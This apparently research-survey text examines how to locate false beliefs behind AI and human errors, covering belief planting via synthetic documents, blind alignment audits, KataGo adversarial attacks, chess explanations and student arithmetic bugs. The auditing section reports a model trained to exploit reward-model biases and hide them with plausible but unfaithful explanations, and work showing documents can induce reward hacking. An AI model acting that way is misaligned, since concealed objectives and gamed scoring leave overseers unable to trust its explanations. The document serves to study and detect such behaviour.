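Most of these experiments remove or disturb a step, often a correct one. That can show that a belief affected the answer, but not that correcting the belief would lead to the right answer. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, erasing a step moved the model from its original answer to a split between two other options.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, are among the few who tried a real correction. They asked models about internet technical standards, where anyone can check a claim against the published documents. When a chain of thought led to a false answer, they edited claims in the reasoning and let the model continue. The models accepted about 72% of the edits, but the false outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Edits early in the chain had more influence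 than later ones.

The low success rate has several possible explanations. The faulty chains contained about seven false claims each on average, so a model could accept one correction and still go wrong because of another false claim. This happened in one of the cases the researchers describe in detail. Lu and colleagues also suggest that the models couldn't properly use a correction that didn't come from their own knowledge, which fits the weak effect of handwritten sentences in the blackmail experiments. It's also possible that the edited claim hadn't influenced the answer.

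None of these studies compared the effects of correcting different false claims in the same chain of reasoning. A better experiment would start from wrong answers and correct each false claim separately, using wording the model itself might produce. If only one correction fixed the answer, and it also fixed the answers to related questions, there would be good reason to call the claim it corrected the mistaken belief.

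## Experiments that plant a known false belief

When a model goes wrong by itself, experimenters have no known answer for which belief was responsible. If they plant a false belief, they know what it is and can compare the model with an unaltered copy. They can then check whether the model's actions follow from the belief and whether the model mentions the belief when it gives its reasons.

Suppose an engineer trains an agent to believe, falsely, that the company backs up every "tmp" folder each night. If this agent deletes `tmp_march` and an unaltered copy doesn't, the planted belief probably caused the deletion. If the agent then explains that the folder held only temporary files, its stated reason leaves out that cause, even if it sounds sensible.

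### Writing a false fact into the training data

The main way to plant a belief is *synthetic document finetuning*. One language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false fact as true, and experimenters train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this as follows:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. One of their facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
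2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, propose specific documents of each kind, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

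Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80. The documents worked much better when they were consistent and stated the fact directly. Making them realistic mattered much less, and naming credible people and institutions made almost no difference.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions about the fact, but it used the fact much less in tasks and reasoning that depended on it indirectly. A model can therefore learn to state a belief that has little influence on what it does.

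### Measuring how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, for example, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to rely on common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
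- *Internal representation* is whether the model's activations treat the fact as true. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate true statements from false ones, and then applied it to the planted fact.

They planted 24 false facts of four kinds, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, using a probe trained to tell planted falsehoods from true statements.

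| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Did the strict probe detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
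| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The less plausible the model found a fact beforehand, the harder it was to plant.

The planting methods also differed in how they performed on the robustness tests. Putting the fact in a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation) worked well when the model only had to use the fact, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Weight edits that replace a stored fact did badly on almost every test. Models trained on documents usually kept the belief, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

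The ordinary probe did not detect this difference. It classified most of the planted facts as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents, so a probe reading alone doesn't show whether a belief will persist when it is argued against.

Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the mistake either. In one chain of thought, a model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. An engineer reading that chain would find the false belief stated outright, alongside the correct temperature. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but it is only one example. The study measured whether answers fit the planted fact, so its scores don't show how often a model gives that fact as its reason.

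Planting obvious errors led to inconsistent behaviour. The model with the false belief about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An engineer who investigated a bad calculation by asking for such a critique might wrongly rule out the belief that caused the mistake.

### False facts placed in the prompt

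Document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe any fact placed in a reserved slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in the slot before it. Then they put new false facts in the slot.

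Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the false fact without mentioning in the answer or chain of thought that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary document finetuning.

This study counts a response that cites the prompt as a failure of belief, but such a response is useful for diagnosis because it shows the engineer where the falsehood came from. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of responses and cited the prompt in about three-quarters of those. After training on 40 other facts, with 500 documents for each, the model came to treat such facts as its own knowledge. It then acted on the false fact in 57% of responses and cited the prompt in fewer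 than half of those.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, which raised the belief rate further. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without deepening its belief. The model's activations are some evidence against this. When the researchers used a tool to translate activations into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model dealt with a false fact, but much less in the trained models.

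### Investigators who didn't know what to look for

Experimenters can also plant a false belief and test whether people who haven't been told what it is can identify it. For a 2025 test of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included preferences for recipes containing chocolate and for answers that recommend films. Further training encouraged the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

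*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The successful teams used searches of the training data, interpretability tools that examine activations, and prompts designed to get round the model's secrecy. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

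AI investigators later played the same game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, winning again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. A single investigator succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%.

The model's own explanations could have revealed the reward-model biases behind its behavior if it had not been trained to hide them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. In one conversation, a user asked why it had given odds alongside a percentage and ended with film recommendations. Before the secrecy training, the model attributed these choices to biases in the reward models. Afterwards, it called the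 odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". After that training, it also almost never revealed the biases in automated interrogations, even when the interrogator already knew about them.

The first answer names the planted belief, though the user helped by asking whether something in the model's training was responsible. The second is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Unlike this model, a model that is simply wrong about a folder has not been trained to keep secrets, so its explanations should be easier to use.

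There is good evidence that the model acted on the planted belief. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases but left five out of that training. The model still came to exploit those five more, although it had only read about them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues also found that text alone can change behaviour. Documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to game its scoring system could make the model do so more or less often.

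But correcting the belief might not have been enough in this case, because the model had the goal of pleasing reward models. If it learned that the 52 biases were invented, it might look for real ones. The later training also rewarded the model for acting on the biases, so its belief about what scores well had become partly true.

*AuditBench* extends the blind test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 51% of the time, averaged across tools, on models trained on documents with milder secrecy training, but 22% of the time on models trained on example conversations with stronger secrecy training.

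One of the tools was a steering vector meant to make the models more honest. It lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Some investigators also misinterpreted accurate evidence. They read summaries that correctly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during conversations, but mistook this for a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

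### One misconception can spread

A planted falsehood can also be a faulty procedure. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated algebra problems with worked solutions, some correct and some containing a specific mistake. In one misconception, the solver multiplies only the last term in the brackets, so 3(2*x* + 5) becomes 2*x* + 15 instead of 6*x* + 15.

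The researchers first trained three small models to solve 16 types of equation with at least 90% accuracy, then trained them on examples of one misconception. As the models learned the mistake, they also got worse at problems where it couldn't apply. Adding correct examples largely solved this for most misconceptions, even with one correct example for every four faulty ones. The models still made the intended mistake on problems where it applied.

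Without the correct examples, only some of the model's new errors follow from the false belief that the experimenters planted, so knowing that belief doesn't explain all of them. Someone trying to explain one of the others could search for a second false belief that doesn't exist.

Training on ten misconceptions at once did no such harm. With enough examples, it raised overall accuracy on correct solutions from 93% to 98%, perhaps because the contrast between several kinds of mistake helped the models recognise correct reasoning. But these models could both reproduce a mistake and solve the same type of problem correctly when asked, so they had learned about the misconceptions without coming to believe them.

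Liu and colleagues also trained models on the wrong final answers alone. These models reproduced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples. Many faulty procedures can lead to the same wrong answer, and the worked steps show which one was used. A chain of thought can likewise show an engineer which mistake led to a bad action, if its steps produced that action. In this experiment the steps did produce the answers, because the same program generated both.

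### Defending a false belief against a correction

A planted belief can also be about the conversation itself. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked models for a haiku about one topic while changing their activations to suggest another. In one case, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, and Ou added an activation pattern that appears when the model is about to write about a quark.

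Ou tested six open models on eight pairs of topics. When asked to quote their request, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 cases. For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the poems were about the injected topic.

The planted belief appeared plainly in the chain of thought, in sentences such as "I need to write a haiku about a quark". Anyone who had the original request could see which belief was wrong. But Ou stresses that the reasoning looks competent and coherent to a reader who doesn't compare it with the request.

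Correcting the belief was much harder than finding it. Even when the prompt included a warning that named the true topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone. Ou examined one model's reasoning more closely and found that in 46% of its chains under this warning, the model made up a story that the user had been confused or had changed their mind. The same warning did work when Ou put the false topic into the prompt as ordinary text, so the models were able to follow corrections.

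Ou also injected instructions to write in French, to reply with a sonnet or not to write a haiku. Asking "Are you sure that's what I asked?" changed nothing. A correction that named the real request restored the right output in all three cases, but the model still referred to the injected instruction in its chain of thought as something the user had originally wanted.

These three cases are single responses from one small model, so they show only that this can happen. Someone who checked only the output would think the belief was gone. An agent told that `tmp_march` held survey data could react similarly by deciding that its colleague now wants to keep the folder, and still delete `tmp_april`.

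### How closely planted beliefs resemble ordinary ones

Experimenters know which false belief they tried to plant, but they still have to find out whether the model holds it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this takes essentially the same methods as finding out what an ordinary model believes. The model might be playing a role, or might treat the planted claim as true only in some contexts, as with the inverse cube law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

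Slocum and colleagues tested the role-playing explanation by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model did well on simple questions but dropped the fact when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their false facts when given the same instruction, so they were probably doing more than pretending. The strict probe could still detect many of the planted beliefs, but this doesn't show that the models disbelieved them. The probe may have been detecting side effects of the training, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

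Planting a false belief can also damage a model's other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A bad action by such a model could therefore come from this wider confusion rather than the planted belief.

Beliefs planted with documents are probably easier to find than most mistakes from ordinary training. The model has read thousands of texts on one subject in a short time, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. They also found that models trained on descriptions of their behaviour confessed more readily than models trained on examples of it. Success rates in these experiments may therefore be higher than they would be for mistakes that a model picked up gradually from many sources.

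The gap is smaller where developers use synthetic documents in ordinary training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the models' intended behaviour, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. An error in such documents could accidentally plant a false belief through much the same process that Slocum and colleagues used.

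Document finetuning is a poorer stand-in for the false beliefs that agents form on their own while working, for example from an incomplete access log. Such a belief may be only minutes old, and the evidence for it is often still in the agent's input. A false fact placed in the prompt of an unaltered model is a closer match, and in Sutradhar and Roger's test, that model usually did state where it got the fact.

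## Errors in chess and Go programs

Board games offer another way, besides planting a belief, to know the truth about an error in advance. In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, so a program's errors never come from missing information about the board. Its goal is also known, because its developers built it to win. A search that looks further ahead can usually show which move was the mistake. The remaining question is why the program chose that move.

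### What an engine gives in place of reasons

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. It reports a move, a score and an *expected line*, the best sequence of moves it found for both sides. The score is usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means White's advantage is worth about one pawn. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) notes that when a modern engine searches enough, people can treat its score and line as the truth about a position.

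Older engines came closer to giving reasons. They calculated the score by adding up terms that a programmer had written, along these lines:

score = material + king safety + pawn structure + mobility

Older chess engines scored a position with a formula that added up separate terms. Anyone could print the terms and see, for instance, that the engine rated a position highly because it was counting 60 centipawns for an attack on the king. Engines such as Stockfish have since replaced these formulas with neural networks, which play better but return only the total score.

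In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a language model to turn a chess engine's output into commentary. They gave the model tags from the engine Leela, such as "blunder" or a better move. The tag for a move's quality depended on how much the move reduced the player's chance of winning. Human judges preferred the resulting commentary to that of an earlier system at least 72% of the time. But the tags contain only a verdict and an alternative, so if the commentary explains *why* a move was a blunder, the explanation comes from the language model.

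### A line that leaves out the best reply

An expected line can still reveal a mistaken belief. In this position, White is to move. (Letters give the column, from White's left, and numbers give the row, from White's side.)

- White: king g1, queen b4, rook d1, pawns a2, f2, g2, h2
- Black: king g8, queen e5, rook e8, pawns b7, f7, g7, h7

Suppose a simple engine recommends taking the pawn on b7 with the queen and reports a score of +100. Its expected line continues with two quiet pawn moves, h6 by Black and h3 by White.

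A much better reply is to move Black's queen to e1 with check. White's queen guarded that square from b4 but can't reach it from b7, so White's only legal move is to take the queen with the rook. Black's rook then takes on e1, which is checkmate because White's own pawns block the king's escape.

To find the error, an engineer can compare the engine's score with a deeper search at each position along the line. Before the capture on b7, the deeper search rates the position as about level. After it, the deeper search finds a forced mate while the engine still reports +100. So the capture was the bad move, and the false belief was that Black had nothing better than a quiet pawn move. The engine expressed that belief only by leaving a move out. (This is algorithmic debugging again, with the deeper search as the oracle.)

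The engineer still has to find out why the engine left out the reply. To save time, the engine may skip replies that give up a queen for a rook. That would be a search error, and examining the missing reply would correct the score.

An error of evaluation occurs when the engine reaches the right position but scores it wrongly. A standard example is an ending in which White has a king, an h-pawn and a light-squared bishop, and Black has only a king, safe in the corner at h8. White is about four pawns ahead in material, but the game is a draw because h8 is a dark square and the bishop can't help drive the king out. Searching further does little good, since most continuations lead to positions the engine also scores at about +400. The engine needs a rule about this ending, much as MYCIN needed a rule it didn't have.

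The distinction isn't always sharp. An evaluation that penalised White's hemmed-in king might have steered the first engine away from the capture, and a long enough search would find the draw in the second example.

### KataGo and circular groups

The best-studied error in a game program is in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Go players take turns placing stones, and connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a group that loses all of them is captured. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the moves that might follow. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches per move.

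*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker places a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring and loses it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, yet it lost to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

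KataGo also produces something close to a stated belief about each part of the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) describes how it forecasts who will own each point, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A confident forecast that Black will own the points occupied by a doomed black group would be an easily visible false belief. But Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo uses this forecast only to speed up its training, not to choose moves, so correcting the forecast alone would not change how it plays.

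Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, used their own networks to make forecasts of this kind for 24 games that KataGo had lost. In their example, a conventional network assigned the doomed black stones to Black, while a second network, with added layers that relate distant points directly, correctly assigned them to White. Across the 24 games, the mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the second network, and the attacker's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. The second network was still far from reliable, since forecasting 0, meaning "undecided", for every point would give an error of 1.

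An ownership forecast can show that the program is wrong about a group, but not what misled it. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the colour of one stone, or making a similarly small edit, so that the ring no longer joined up. They chose edits that left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited positions very differently, so the closed ring itself caused the difference.

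Two or three of the 256 channels in one layer of the network changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels changed after KataGo had trained on circular positions. Wang and colleagues think these channels may only reflect a problem that begins in earlier layers.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspected that the network had learned a local method of judging groups. Such a method might pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone, which works for a group that branches but can count the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. He thought the cause might be the network's convolutional design, which combines information from neighbouring points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead. It lost 78% of games to a circular attack, even with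 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Ju and colleagues' results suggest that it matters. Researchers know quite precisely when KataGo goes wrong, but they haven't established what false rule it follows.

The case also shows that a stronger search can miss a mistake. A Go expert on Wang's team picked ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But in five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion, so someone relying on that search to find the mistake would have concluded that there wasn't one.

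### What training repaired

Wang and colleagues' first attack caused KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, but it only blocked the network's bad action and didn't correct whatever error had led it to pass.

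Correcting the circular error required retraining KataGo. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its practice games started from circular positions that Wu had selected by hand, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues found that the original attacker could no longer win a game against the retrained networks, but their figures and Wang's show that new attackers trained against those networks could.

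| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before the correction | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |

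The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, and it had been training on circular positions for almost a year and a half. The attack that beat it used a larger, more elongated ring. The new rings look much like the old ones to a human, and the defence is still to capture the stones inside before losing the ring, which an amateur can do virtually every time.

KataGo learned about the rings it had trained on, and perhaps some similar ones, but not that rings of stones in general can be captured like any other group. Similarly, the agent could be taught about `tmp_march` and still delete `tmp_april`.

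The gift attack exploits a separate error. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so the relevant information is available, but KataGo fails to use it in time.

Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defending network usually beat the earlier attackers, but the last of these attackers still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Correction seems to make new attacks harder to find. The researchers think training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

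### Changing one square of an Othello board

Experiments on Othello, a simpler game, came closer to changing a single belief. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of moves. They did not show it a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with very few errors. They then trained a probe to identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probe was wrong for less than 2% of squares.

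Next, they altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, for instance as black instead of white, and checked which moves the model now predicted. The model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 2.7 moves on average before the edit and about 0.1 after it. The edits worked even for boards that no real game could produce.

This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves, since changing how it represents one square changes its moves as the new board requires. The case was favourable, though, because there were only 64 squares to consider and the researchers caused the errors themselves instead of tracing ones the model had made. The edit also changed only the model's current activations, so the correction did not last.

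A probe can also miss a belief that is present if the researcher describes the belief in the wrong terms. A linear probe did badly at telling black discs from white ones. Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe worked well at telling the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

### Explanations of chess moves in words

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested how much a language model's explanation of a chess move reveals about the model's choice. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova masked every direct mention of the move, then gave the position and the masked explanation to a reader model, which had to guess the move.

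When the reader was GPT-4.1-mini itself, it recovered the chosen move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation. As readers, Llama-3.3-70B recovered it in only 7% to 8% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 6% to 10%. Parfenova also gave these two models different kinds of information about 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often they recovered the chosen move.

| What the reader received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
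| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations added so little beyond the position itself that the difference could be due to chance. These readers are a harsh test, because they gave a usable answer less than half the time when the explanation was masked. But the 38% to 40% figure is also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini might often repeat its move because it is the same model given the same position, and the controls with the other two readers can't rule that out.

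Familiar chess vocabulary made the explanations more convincing without making the moves much better. In pawn endings, the reader recovered the chosen move 55% of the time when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as a passed pawn, and 26% of the time when it didn't. The chosen move was correct in 14% of the cases that mentioned a theme and 11% of those that didn't. In rook endings, the chosen move was correct less often when the explanation mentioned an expected theme (9%) than when it didn't (14%).

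### Models trained to play and explain

GPT-4.1-mini plays chess poorly, and only about half the moves it chose were legal. Bhaskar and colleagues built a much stronger model, QUEEN, by connecting a small language model to Leela's neural network. QUEEN writes an explanation in prose, followed by its recommended move, an expected line and an evaluation.

QUEEN's training used a form of search in words. For each position, the model explained what would happen after three promising moves, and another language model combined these into one explanation of why the best move was best. Where the new explanation's expected line of play first differed from the old explanation's, the researchers checked the new move with Stockfish and discarded the new explanation if that move was illegal or worse than the old one. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of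 a typical grandmaster.

On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but its whole expected line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. In 22.8% of the puzzles, then, it supported a sound move with a faulty line. It did the same in 30.5% of 1,000 ordinary positions. A good move therefore does not guarantee that the beliefs offered in its support are true. The expected line is probably the most useful part of the explanation for diagnosis, because an engine can check it move by move and find the first mistake.

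QUEEN's written explanations are less dependable. A language model judge scored them 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Bhaskar and colleagues say that invented themes can persist through the rounds of training.

They also checked whether QUEEN was merely copying Leela's choice and adding a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move first and justify it afterwards. In the shortened example the researchers print, the move comes before any reasons for it.

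### From the chosen move to the false belief

Even a perfect score on Parfenova's test wouldn't show that explanations can be used to locate mistaken beliefs. Suppose a masked explanation reads, "I bring my king closer so that my pawn can promote." A reader could easily work out which king move the model chose. But if the move loses because the opponent's pawn promotes first, the model's mistaken belief was about which pawn would promote first, and that belief is missing from the explanation.

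*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained a model to make its Go commentary agree with KataGo's estimated chance of winning. When the experimenters swapped the label attached to the commentary, the model followed the new label 55% of the time and the original 14%. Without this training, it followed them 20% and 21% of the time. The training made the commentary a better guide to who was ahead, but a false belief about one group of stones could still cause a wrong estimate.

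Pairs of nearly identical positions can expose a more specific mistake. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model understood atari, the Go term for a group with only one liberty left. In each of 1,000 pairs, the same move put a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it said the move gave atari both times. It may have learned to associate atari with groups that have few liberties, without reliably checking that exactly one is left.

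## Students' explanations and the misconceptions behind wrong answers

Teachers can also use pairs of similar problems to find out what a student has misunderstood. Education researchers diagnosed wrong answers this way decades before language models existed, and they have tested whether a diagnosis helps to correct the mistake. In this research, a *misconception* is a false belief or faulty procedure that a learner applies consistently.

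### Diagnosis from answers alone

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a student makes a mistake, not just identify it. Their program, BUGGY, represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller skills, including borrowing. They called a misconception a *bug*, as in a computer program, and represented it as a small change to one part of the correct procedure.

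Suppose a student works out 52 − 27 by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. She takes 2 from 7 in the units column and 2 from 5 in the tens column, so her answer is 35 instead of 25.

Another student also answers 35, but he does borrow. He turns the 2 into 12 and takes away 7 to get 5. He doesn't know that he should then reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4, so he writes 3 there as well.

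A teacher can tell these two bugs apart by asking for 50 − 27. The student who takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 37, and the one who borrows without reducing the next column answers 33. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) lists a narrower bug that makes the choice of problem harder. A student with this bug thinks that 0 − 7 is 7, but may subtract correctly when there is no zero.

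| Procedure | 52 − 27 | 50 − 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 25 | 23 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 37 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 35 | 33 |
| Treats 0 − 7 as 7 | 25 | 37 |

Neither problem alone can distinguish all the procedures, because on each problem at least two procedures give the same answer. But no two procedures give the same pair of answers.

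A bug could still match two of a student's answers by chance. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, therefore required a bug to reproduce every answer the student gave on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They also distinguished bugs from *slips*, in which a student does something she didn't intend.

Burton later automated the diagnosis with a program called DEBUGGY. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that an analysis of thousands of students' work found 76 subtraction bugs. One study also counted how many American schoolchildren had stable bugs, which stayed the same from problem to problem.

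| School year | Had stable bugs | Had no bugs | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third grade (about age 8) | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth grade | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth grade | 13% | 60% | 27% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. It probably includes students whose mistakes kept changing or matched no known bug. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed.

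### One gap behind several mistakes

VanLehn attributes some of the changing mistakes to textbook examples. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A student taught with these problems may remember both descriptions.

The two descriptions conflict on a problem such as 365 − 109. The student needs to borrow for the units column, but no column is both next to it and leftmost. If nobody is there to help, she improvises:

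- If she borrows from the hundreds column, she gets 166.
- If she borrows from the tens column, she gets 256, which is correct.
- If she borrows without reducing any column, she gets 266.

VanLehn reproduces a test on which one student did all three. Brown and VanLehn had predicted this switching between bugs before anyone had evidence of it, which is good support for the theory.

A teacher who saw only the answer 166 might conclude that the student thinks she should borrow from the hundreds column, and correct that. On the next problem the student might stop reducing any column, because she still doesn't know where to borrow from. Her rule worked for every problem she had practised, and she needed a lesson on three-column problems. MYCIN's mistake about the bacteria also came from a missing rule.

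Some students keep the same bug even when tested six months apart. VanLehn suggests that they improvised an answer once and then learned from it as though a teacher had shown it to them, though he calls this part of the theory mostly speculation. He also warns that arithmetic procedures mean very little to most students, who treat them as arbitrary rules for moving symbols around. A bug may therefore reflect a belief about what to write next rather than a belief about numbers.

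### What a student's working adds

Some pairs of bugs give the same answer on every problem. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes two ways to get *x* = 5 from 3*x* = 5. One student turns 3*x* into *x* + 3, then subtracts 3 from the left side only. Another divides only the left side by 3. Changing the numbers won't distinguish the two bugs, because both methods always give the number on the right.

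The students' written steps show which of the two methods they used. PIXIE, a tutoring program for algebra, compared a student's steps with a library of faulty methods. For harder problems, the library contained up to 12 ways of reaching the same wrong answer. In one example, a student solved 3*x* + 4 = 19 and answered 19, after writing the single line 7*x* = 19. From that line, PIXIE identified a method in which the student adds 3*x* and 4 to get 7*x*, then divides only one side by 7. PIXIE displayed this method and asked whether the student had done something similar, and the student said yes.

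Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, measured how much a student's steps help a language model diagnose a misconception. They turned 101 misconceptions from education research into small programs that produce a wrong answer and the steps leading to it. They then showed nine open models one mistake and asked how the same student would answer another problem.

In one example, a student works out √(8² + 25) as 8 + 5 = 13. The next problem asks for the straight-line distance from the start after someone walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The right answer is about 8.5 blocks, but a student with this misconception would say 11. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

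| What the model saw | Next problem of the same type | Next problem of a different type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer only | 56.1% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answer and steps | 64.6% | 46.5% |

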